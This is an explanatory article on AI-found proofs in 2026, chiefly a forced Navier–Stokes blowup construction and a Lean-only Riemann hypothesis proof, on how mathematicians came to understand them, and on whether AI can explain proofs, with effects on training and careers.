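No one is known to have read either of the two most famous AI proofs of 2026 in full before it was released. OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September, and Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Both are far longer than the four short proofs, so they are a harder test of whether people can come to understand an AI proof after its release. By 8 December, specialists had had three months with the Navier–Stokes proof and eighteen days with the Riemann hypothesis proof.

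### The Navier–Stokes question

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, or internal friction, and f any outside force. If we set the density to 1, the equations are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
∇ · u = 0
```

The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side shows what causes it: differences in pressure, friction with neighbouring fluid moving at a different speed, and outside forces such as the push of a propeller. The second line means that nothing can compress the fluid.

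The term (u · ∇)u causes most of the difficulty. It multiplies the velocity by the velocity's own rate of change in space, so fast motion can produce even faster motion. Friction counteracts this by evening out sharp differences in velocity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether friction is always enough to keep a flow smooth if it starts out smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. Otherwise, the speed at some point might become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or a singularity.

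Real fluids consist of molecules, so they can't literally do this. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that planes will stay in the air and weather forecasts will still work.

### What the outside force changes

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem. It lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the question. Two say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two say that blowup is possible, and they allow a smooth outside force.

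Allowing a force might seem to make the problem trivial. One could write down any flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over "the force". Two toy equations for a single quantity x show why this usually fails:

```
x′ = f         x = 1/(1 − t) needs f = 1/(1 − t)²
x′ = x² + f    x = 1/(1 − t) needs f = 0
```

In both cases x becomes infinite at t = 1. In the first, x blows up only because the force also becomes infinite. In the second, x drives its own growth without any force. Since the force in the Clay problem must stay smooth even at the moment of blowup, a solution has to be more like the second case. The fluid's own feedback must cause nearly all the growth, so that the force supplying the rest stays smooth.

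### An infinite cascade

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine for *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Most people looking for singularities in fluids relied heavily on computers, but Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method in his 2021 dissertation that didn't use them. The two then built singular flows out of infinitely many layers, none of which is singular by itself.

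Tao (2026) explained how the layers interact. One starts with a slowly varying flow and adds a small, localised, rapid ripple. The slow flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the slow flow. At the right moment the ripple becomes dominant and amplifies an even finer ripple. If, to use invented numbers, the first such transition lasts half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one second. If the layers also get faster without limit, the fluid's speed grows without limit within that second.

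Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without friction), but that result did not meet Clay's conditions.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent about a year on this approach, using several AI models. In August they proved blowup for the three-dimensional Euler equations with a smooth force, and Lean verified the proof on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read". They then worked through it step by step, and by early September Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao in the half-hour call that impressed Gamburd. When they released their three papers on 7 September, he still apologised for one as "AI slop".

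So even in this case, which Gamburd considers legible, the computer-checked proof came before the explanation. The explanation followed in about two weeks because two experts who already knew the method set out to provide it.

### What OpenAI's agents built

OpenAI announced its result about twelve hours later, and the two groups disagree about how the company came to try the same approach. Its agents proved that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that makes a fluid initially at rest blow up at time 1 while its energy stays finite.

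About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and another AI model took 17 more to formalise it. The written proof is 166 pages long, and the formalisation is 616,000 lines of Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, the agents exchanged almost five million messages, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI's staff carried ideas between teams of agents. In Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one of the staff, Dan Roberts, compares this to a bumble bee's cross-pollination.

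At the centre of the construction is a vortex that collapses towards a point. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, list how its measurements change. If τ is the time left before the blowup, they are roughly:

```
radius               τ^(1/2)
height               τ^(1/2 − h)
speed, at most       τ^(−1/2 − h)      where 0 < h < 1/100
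```

Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the vortex's radius shrinks tenfold, its height shrinks slightly less than tenfold, and the limit on its speed rises slightly more than tenfold.

Substituting this vortex into the equations leaves a remainder that becomes singular, so the vortex alone doesn't solve them with a smooth force. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, explain in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) that adding rapidly oscillating pulses around the vortex fixes this. A rapid wave such as cos kx averages to zero, but its square averages to ½. Because the term (u · ∇)u multiplies the velocity by itself, pulses that average to zero can still have a steady effect on the slower flow. The proof uses pulses whose steady effect cancels the singular part of the remainder, and what is left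 is smooth enough to serve as the force.

Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted groups relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. OpenAI's proof draws on their work most clearly in its plan to look for blowup with a smooth force. It is harder for an outsider to judge how much of their cascade remains in the finished proof, because its single collapsing vortex looks rather different from their endless tower of layers.

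### As written and as meant

OpenAI's theorem proves the two statements on Clay's list that allow a force. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the theorem does not address the two unforced ones. Fefferman, who wrote the list, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Other experts are less satisfied. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most of them usually leave the force out of the equations, because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow blows up. The new construction depends on the force, and nobody knew in September whether it could be removed. Some people might therefore say that OpenAI had found a loophole.

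Some earlier singularities needed a wall or other boundary. Fefferman finds blowup without a boundary more interesting because then "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". That could also be a reason to care about blowup without a force.

Both sides have a point, but they are addressing different questions. The Clay Institute explicitly allowed a smooth force, so excluding it afterwards would be unfair to anyone who took the problem as written. But people who wanted to know what a fluid can do without an external force did not get their answer on 8 September. It is up to the institute to decide whether the theorem earns the prize.

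### What specialists learned about the blowup

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved part of this complaint in a paper posted later in September. They showed that in OpenAI's construction the force can be neither zero nor real analytic near the singular point.

A real analytic function is one that equals a power series near every point. This is a stronger condition than smoothness, because the function's values in any small region determine it everywhere. If a real analytic function is zero in a small ball, it is zero throughout, whereas a smooth function can be zero in one region and gradually become nonzero in the next. A force of zero is real analytic, so the theorem also covers the unforced case.

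Their proof uses an easily overlooked feature of OpenAI's flow. The flow is exactly symmetric about an axis close to the singular point, and the pulses that break the symmetry lie further out. If the force were real analytic, then by a classical theorem the velocity would be too, at every moment before the blowup. So would the difference between the flow and a copy of it rotated about the axis by any angle. That difference is zero near the singular point, where the flow is symmetric, so it would have to be zero everywhere. The whole flow would then be symmetric, which contradicts the presence of the asymmetric pulses, so the force cannot be real analytic.

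The second half of the proof shows that a symmetric flow with this vortex's rates of growth can't blow up. Constantin and colleagues zoom in on the supposed singular point, using one scale for distances from the axis and another for distances along it, because the vortex shrinks at different rates in the two directions. They then show that the rotation in the limit would have to be zero, which rules out the growth that a blowup requires.

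Mathematicians now know partly why the construction works. The vortex can't produce the singularity without the asymmetric pulses. Mathematicians also know that gradually turning down the force in this design can't produce an unforced blowup. This is the relevant kind of understanding, because it explains a feature of the proof and shows people where else to look.

Constantin and colleagues state that they have not verified OpenAI's proof. Their appendix lists the statements they take from it and where each appears in the manuscript. They used the proof as a black box, apart from a few features they studied closely, and this was enough to produce new mathematics within weeks.

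In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), Lei and Ren rewrote the construction of the vortex in "a readable and accessible version" and used a new model to explain its inner core more clearly. They add, "We claim no original mathematical contribution." *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covers the pulses. In November they published a self-contained, simplified proof that makes both the vortex and the pulses easier to construct. Its main argument is about 115 pages long.

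That proof is still long, and only specialists will follow it. But it offers some protection against the mismatch that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found between OpenAI's prose and its Lean code. Readers who want to know why the theorem is true can now study an argument that two people have reworked from start to finish.

### Blowup without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that they had removed the force. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this would have been huge news if the Riemann hypothesis had not overshadowed it the same day.

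Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that day's three results from most to least digested. The first was unforced blowup for the Euler equations, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which has a human-readable proof and a Lean version. The second was unforced blowup for Navier–Stokes, whose write-up Torres describes as readable but incomplete. The Riemann hypothesis was last because its proof was available only in Lean.

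If Alpöge and Buckmaster complete the Navier–Stokes write-up, they will have answered the question as most experts meant it. The dispute over the loophole will then matter mainly for the prize.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as a sum over all whole numbers. Leonhard Euler found that the same function is a product over the primes:

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...
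     = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) · 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) · 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) · ...
```

The two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. For s = 2, both equal π²/6, or about 1.645. The sum has a finite value only when s is greater than 1, but Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, the first of which is near ½ + 14.13i. Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is that all these other zeros have real part ½.

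Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the zero's real part determines how quickly the wave grows. A zero with real part ½ gives a wave of size about √x, while one with real part 0.8 would give a wave of size about x^0.8. For x = 10¹⁰, these sizes are about 100,000 and 100 million. The √x in Schoenfeld's bound comes from the zeros with real part ½.

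### The note and the archive

Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof in a four-page document that does not include the proof itself. Fukui (2026) explains in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge left it out because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. He released the proof only as a Lean archive of 17,374,215 lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, after dozens of people reported compiling it.

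The same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians could read it, which they could not do with the AI proof, but they did not yet have the same reason to trust it. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

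The second of these quickly became shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day.

Explanations for human readers took longer. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality but does not prove thirteen of the statements that the inequality depends on. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) provided a complete version by the end of the month. It follows Sernau's arrangement and relies on published mathematics rather than on the Lean code. It is almost 700 pages long, whereas Alpöge had estimated at least 250,000 pages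 for the original.

### Why the proof works

Specialists can now describe the strategy, which starts from an older theorem. An equation such as y² = x³ + 1 can also be considered using only remainders on division by a prime p. It then has about p solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that their number differs from p by at most 2√p. André Weil proved this and much more in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary method in 1969.

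Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

Fukui reports that Alpöge set out to transfer this method to the ordinary primes. Multiplicity depends on derivatives. For example, x² has a double zero at 0 because both x² and its derivative are zero there. The method doesn't transfer directly because one can't differentiate a whole number. In the new proof, a long chain of operations called theta lifts replaces multiplicity. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one space into a highly symmetric function on another.

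Liu then estimates one quantity in two ways. The quantity is a determinant, which measures the volume that a large family of these functions spans. The upper estimate comes from Hadamard's inequality, by which the volume of a slanted box is at most the product of the lengths of its sides. The lower estimate comes from arithmetic, and generalises the fact that a whole number other than zero can't be smaller than 1 in size. Let R be the error in a weighted count of primes, m the number of lifts in the chain, A a very large quantity that appears in both estimates, and E the smaller errors. Stripped of detail, the comparison is:

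```
A − E  ≤  size of the determinant  ≤  A − mR + E
so  mR ≤ 2E
```

The large quantity A cancels. If R were too big, the upper estimate would fall below the lower one, which is impossible. A longer chain therefore forces a smaller error in the prime count.

Liu uses about √x lifts to study the primes up to x. The formula would give 1,024 lifts for x = 1,000,000, though the argument concerns much larger values. With suitable scaling, the error is then at most about 1/√x, apart from factors that grow very slowly. A zero with real part 0.6 would repeatedly push the error to about x^(−0.4), which is larger than 1/√x, so there can't be such a zero. The same reasoning excludes every real part above ½, and a symmetry of the zeta function excludes those below. With only about x^(1/3) lifts and nothing else changed, the argument would exclude only real parts above ⅔.

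That explains where the ½ comes from, which nobody could have worked out from the Lean code alone. The proof still isn't simple. Most of Liu's pages establish the two estimates, and the lower one needs some of the most advanced tools in number theory. Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

People have also begun to adapt the method. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom Math released separate papers extending it to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems, called totally real and CM fields. Both papers use the same comparison of determinants, but they get from one family to the other in different ways. These families don't include the number systems that Hooley needed for his theorem on repeating decimals, so that theorem still depends on an unproved assumption.

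Lean has checked Sernau's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not Liu's 700-page written explanation. If Liu's text contains a mistake, the Riemann hypothesis is still true, but part of the explanation may be wrong. Liu thanks AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for help with drafting, reasoning and auditing, and thanks a reader for finding an error. A written proof also doesn't show how many people have understood it.

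### Has only the order changed?

| Proof | On release | On 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Unread (8 September) | Partly digested |
| Riemann hypothesis, original archive | Unreadable (20 November) | Unreadable |
| Riemann hypothesis, shorter versions | Unread (25–30 November) | Partly digested |

The Riemann hypothesis has two rows because the first archive is unreadable, but the theorem now has other proofs that people can work through. Reading Liu's version at five pages a day would take about 140 days.

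One could conclude that only the order has changed, and that people now understand a proof after they are certain of it rather than before. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works with AI and Lean, comes close to this view. He argues that once a kernel can check a proof, two jobs remain for people: deciding what the formal statement should be, and working out why it is true. He calls the second "the real scholarship".

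The dates support him to some extent. Nobody had to wait decades for the ideas in either proof, and understanding one AI proof may have helped someone find another. In October, number theorists were studying a new argument that Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical zeros would be a particularly troublesome exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge immediately recognised a version of Stepanov's method without multiplicity in the argument. But he says he saw that the Riemann hypothesis was within reach only later, when he had a new proof of the theorems of Weil and Pierre Deligne. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited people to explore related arguments on the same subject with AI, in a way meant to add to human understanding rather than replace it.

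But the order may affect how much people end up understanding. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He said the answer had little direct practical use and was valuable largely for what people would learn while looking for it. He later told Metz that OpenAI was like a guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall, after which people "don't spend as much time looking for other paths".

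The first three months don't bear out the strongest form of this warning. Constantin and colleagues looked beyond the path and found where it can't lead. But Lei and Ren spent much of the autumn improving the path itself, as Tao expected, and nobody knows what they would have discovered otherwise. The next advance also came from people using AI heavily, while others were still working to understand the first proof. If that continues, human understanding could fall further behind new results even as it grows.

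When a person found a proof, at least one person could usually explain it, but when an AI finds one, somebody has to volunteer to explain it. Famous problems attract volunteers. On 1 December, eleven days after Alpöge's announcement, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release are unlikely to draw such a large audience.

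## Can AI explain proofs as well as find them?

An AI could explain an AI proof in place of a human volunteer. Levent Doğan, the Munich researcher who found the Fields medallists' declaration naive, raised this possibility in his reply on Proofs and Prompts. He asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but still be unable to explain them.

If AI learns to explain its proofs well, the medallists have less to worry about. People might get the ideas behind a theorem within hours of the theorem itself, rather than spending weeks extracting them from a Lean archive. There is some early evidence for this. Rubinstein and Liu both used AI to help explain the Riemann proof, but people directed both projects and decided what needed explaining.

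Mathematicians are less happy with what AI systems write on their own. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, complains that each paragraph looks reasonable but the text as a whole goes nowhere. Elementary details take up several paragraphs, while the key point is hidden in a turn of phrase. The Economist, quoted by Gamburd, noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had "little of the explanatory detail which mathematicians typically provide". Cohn makes a similar complaint about "math slop".

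Earlier in 2026, people usually rewrote AI proofs to make them readable. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) describes an Erdős problem that two AI systems solved with a Lean proof. The mathematician Sothanaphan then turned that proof into an ordinary readable argument. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function took more work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Claude tried more than 600 initial ideas and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, or roughly 23 million words. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument.

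### Ability, rewards or demand

The models may lack the ability to explain proofs, their training may not reward clear explanations, or people may not have asked for them. If nobody has asked, a better prompt should help. If training is the problem, developers need a way to score clarity. If the ability is missing, the answer to Doğan's question is that the models can't explain their proofs, at least for now.

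Training is probably part of the cause, since a proof checker gives the same result for a clear proof and a muddled one. Demand for explanations has also been weak. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that expository work "counts negative" under the profession's unwritten rules, and quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who called it "work for second-rate minds". A company that wanted to impress mathematicians therefore had more reason to announce a theorem than to perfect an explanation.

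In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models 382 competition problems at high-school level and compared only the correct, complete solutions. To measure wordiness, they had a strong model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then divided the original length by the shortened length. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.5, the score of a 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words. For other qualities, such as how easy a proof is to follow, an AI judge compared proofs in pairs.

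Accuracy in solving problems was only weakly correlated with most of these qualities, with rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. But the three most accurate models also took first place for being concise, avoiding heavy calculation and being easy to follow. So there is no sign that models have to write worse proofs to solve more problems.

The researchers then asked 11 of the models to change their style. A strong request for brevity typically raised a model's rating on the study's scale enough to win about 94% of comparisons with its original style. But the models also began to skip steps that needed proof, and the median drop in accuracy was 10.9 percentage points. Asking for proofs that were easier to follow typically raised the rating only enough to win about 54% of comparisons.

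Models therefore seem able to cut most of their wordiness when asked, but making a proof easier to follow is harder for them. The result on ease of following is less certain, because a school-level problem may not have a much simpler solution and the judge was itself an AI model. *LeanTutor* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such judges. Its developers had people score AI feedback on incorrect proofs, then had GPT-4 do the same, and discarded GPT-4's scores because they didn't match the human ones. Petrov and colleagues used a newer judge and checked it separately, but they did not test whether readers learned more from the proofs it preferred.

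### Euclid's propositions, proved again

A proof's style also includes what it builds on. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that derives 465 propositions of geometry and number theory from a few starting points. Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved them once. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could use, but no human proof. It also had to list everything it used. The researchers compared the models' lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

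Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of results that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Suppose one proof cites A, B and C, and another cites B, C, D and E. They share two results out of five, so their similarity is 0.4. Two proofs with identical lists score 1.

The three Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other, but only about 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Even when the AI proofs cited earlier propositions, they tended to cite ones from further back. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

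Their example is Proposition 18 of Book V, where the AI proof and Heath's have no citations in common. In modern notation, it says that if a/b = c/d, then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Today one would just add 1 to both sides, but Euclid did not treat ratios as numbers. He called two ratios equal if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. His proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions. The AI proof goes back to the definition and checks it directly, which one can do like this:

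```
If n ≤ m:  m(a + b) > nb  and  m(c + d) > nd, always.
If n > m:  m(a + b) compares with nb as ma does with (n − m)b,
           m(c + d) compares with nd as mc does with (n − m)d.
```

By assumption, ma compares with (n − m)b as mc does with (n − m)d, so the new ratios are equal too.

This isn't obviously worse for a reader. Someone who knows the three earlier propositions may prefer Euclid's argument, but a newcomer may find the direct check easier. The direct check also avoids a well-known weakness in Euclid's proof, which assumes without argument that a fourth proportional exists. In a long modern proof, though, rebuilding familiar results could obscure the main idea with steps that an expert would replace with a single citation.

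The figure of 0.68 compares one model only with itself. Different models also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled Heath, but the study has only one human version of each proof, so it can't show how closely two human authors would have matched. Some of the gap between the models and Heath arises simply because Heath often leaves definitions and axioms unstated. The study classified about 68% of Opus's final proofs as following the same logical route as Heath's at a different level of detail, and 27% as taking a different route. No readers rated the proofs, so the study's suggestion that this style makes AI proofs harder to read is only a hypothesis.

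In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions to basic ones, but this had almost no effect. So the model doesn't favor basic propositions simply because nobody asked it for established ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability to do otherwise or whether its training causes the habit. Li and colleagues suggest training models on human proofs or rewarding them for citing established results, but they haven't tried either.

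A more elaborate system can make AI follow a human proof, at least when one exists. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method for translating Euclid's proofs into Lean while keeping his steps. Reviewers saw the textbook proof beside two anonymous Lean versions, one from the new method and one from an earlier project. In 127 reviews of propositions from Book I, they preferred the new version 73.2% of the time for how well it represented the textbook proof and 62.2% of the time overall. The method is useful for checking a known argument, but Euclid had already supplied the explanation, and somebody would first have to find one for a new AI proof.

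### A prover without human theories

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that shows why some proofs might be harder to explain than others. His former student Jacob Tsimerman had asked him what an AI system would have to do for Sarnak to take it seriously. Sarnak answered in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025 and again in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society in August 2026. According to Gamburd, Sarnak calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without using records of human games.

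A prover taking the test would have no access to outside data or mathematical theories. It would receive the Ramanujan conjecture as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it and have to decide whether it is true. The conjecture concerns the numbers that appear when one multiplies out an infinite product:

```
x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ ...
   = x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + 4830x⁵ − ...
```

For every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ should have size at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the size is 24 and the limit is about 91. For p = 5, the size is 4,830 and the limit is about 13,975. Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check such cases. But Pierre Deligne's proof for every prime, completed in 1974, relied on a vast theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed to study the solutions of equations.

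Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail, as it would with most theorems whose known proofs depend on theories like this one. He thinks mathematicians need theories to understand and communicate ideas. If the prover passes, people would know that important statements are true without understanding why, and he says they would have to "rethink what mathematics is". Gowers's test is whether a proof's method seems natural with hindsight, while Sarnak's is whether a prover needs human concepts at all.

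If Sarnak's prediction is right, it would help Doğan's case, because a system that needs theories to prove deep theorems already works with the material people use to build explanations, even if it presents that material badly. A system that passed the test might have no such material, or it might have invented its own theories, which people could learn. A pass alone therefore wouldn't show that its proofs were beyond explanation. A failure would show even less, because a stronger prover might succeed later.

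The systems behind the famous AI proofs of 2026 had all learned from human mathematics, so none of those proofs counts as an attempt to do mathematics without it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run started from work that people had published, so Gamburd compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that Sarnak treats as an extension of human chess theory. The Riemann proof also uses existing theories, which is one reason specialists could describe its strategy within days.

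An AI proof that depends on a new theory would be a harder case. In August, Schneier on Security reported seeing no AI system develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, and described the systems as weak at building deep theories. The definition behind Alpöge's December results may be an early exception.

### Other work for AI

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) objects to the idea that AI for mathematics "amounts to asking AI to prove our theorems". He wants a more expansive and optimistic view of how mathematicians can use the technology. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), he had already urged colleagues to keep up with AI and to think about how it would disrupt their work. He also welcomed a new US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, which exists to help mathematicians adopt such tools.

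AI has helped in a different way in knot theory. Moradifam describes how researchers used machine learning to find an unexpected relationship between the algebraic properties of knots and their geometry. Mathematicians, not the AI system, turned this pattern into a theorem, so they had worked out why it held by the time they could be sure of it.

Avigad also recalls an earlier complaint about unreadable mathematics. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that Serge Lang's *Diophantine Geometry* had "disfigured" Siegel's own contributions and made them "unintelligible". Siegel feared that "senseless abstraction" would destroy mathematics by the end of the century. Lang's abstract style is now ordinary in number theory, and perhaps some AI proofs will also come to seem normal. But Lang was writing for readers who wanted to learn the new methods, and if a step in an AI proof has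 no purpose, readers won't find one by getting used to the style.

Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models to look for references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code, suggest approaches, search for counterexamples and try to prove things. When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically. Agreement between models doesn't count as independent confirmation, because they tend to make related mistakes. A typical mistake is an extra assumption in a long passage of otherwise sensible mathematics, and spotting it takes expertise.

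Models can already explain existing mathematics well enough for an expert to find them useful. Idrissi has seen much less evidence that they can do sustained theory-building or decide which results should organise a paper. Explaining a new proof well depends on the ability to choose between results in this way, because the writer has to know what matters most.

Suppose an AI system settled a question that had bothered Idrissi for years about configuration spaces, which describe the possible arrangements of several points. Idrissi would be interested, and accepts that the answer alone could be very valuable, but wouldn't consider the work "done" until someone understood why it was true.

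### Can anyone hand over understanding?

Even a perfect explanation may not be enough if, as Cohn argues, readers have to rework ideas for themselves. Moradifam makes a similar point about students, who may mistake the clarity of a fluent AI solution for their own understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and people usually discover it when they try to explain the idea without the text.

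Moradifam also worries that researchers will become interpreters of results rather than builders of them. But that doesn't have to happen just because they are given the result first. Every student who understands Pythagoras' theorem learned it from somebody else and then worked through a proof. The outcome depends on whether readers do that work, and AI can make it easier to do or to avoid.

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tried to make proofs easier to work through. They used AI to translate short written proofs into Lean and to link each written step to the matching code. Readers can then pick a number and see how each step applies to it, trace where a fact came from, or pick a number that violates the theorem's assumptions and see where the proof fails.

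Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and the Gemini chatbot. One of the theorems says that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. For n = 1, it is 25. The proof pairs the outer numbers and the inner ones:

```
n(n + 3)       = p
(n + 1)(n + 2) = p + 2
p(p + 2) + 1   = (p + 1)²
```

The students later answered questions from memory, including how the theorem might be generalised. A student who had used the new tool saw that if the spacing between the numbers changes, the constant added to their product must change too. With numbers two apart, the constant is 16 instead of 1, so 1 · 3 · 5 · 7 + 16 = 121, or 11². A student who had used the chatbot noticed the constant difference between the pairs but still added 1.

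These two students had typical scores for their groups. On the detailed questions, answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after students used the new tool and 1.67 after they used the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool each student had used also preferred the proof descriptions from the new tool's users, in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. But those students were no better at putting scrambled steps back in order, so the tool may have helped them more with understanding the reasons for the steps than with remembering their order.

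The study was small, and the instructor's preference partly reflected more precise notation. Still, both groups had AI help, and the chatbot group could have asked for as many examples and explanations as they liked, but they asked 2.8 questions on average. The difference between the groups suggests that AI may teach more by giving readers something to try out than by writing better prose on request.

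It could do other parts of a tutor's job, such as giving a hint instead of a solution or asking a reader to defend a step. The prototype handles only short algebraic proofs in which a reader can substitute numbers. For a proof as long as Liu's, an AI system would first have to find small cases that show the main idea. Choosing those cases takes the kind of judgement that Idrissi has rarely seen from the models.

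## What happens to training, careers and credit when machines prove theorems?

People take years to learn which parts of a proof matter, and they mostly learn this while trying to prove theorems that will earn them a degree, a job or a promotion. If machines prove those theorems first, people may lose their main practical reason to spend years learning this. AI proofs could then indirectly harm human understanding, even if every proof is correct and somebody eventually explains it.

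### How theorems pay for understanding

In the United States, mathematicians who want a permanent research job usually complete a long doctorate, spend several years in temporary postdoctoral posts, and then compete for a few tenure-track positions, which can become permanent. Who gets one depends largely on publishing in leading journals, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about young mathematicians and AI. Until recently, nobody could write many good papers without understanding a field deeply. Universities that hired people for their theorems therefore also got people who could teach the subject, referee papers and answer other people's questions.

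Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, calls this arrangement the "theorem economy". In an old preprint, he proved a theorem whose proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal. Instead he concentrated on a paper that used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that paper permanently raised his standing. He now describes the self who solved the conjecture as "a social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

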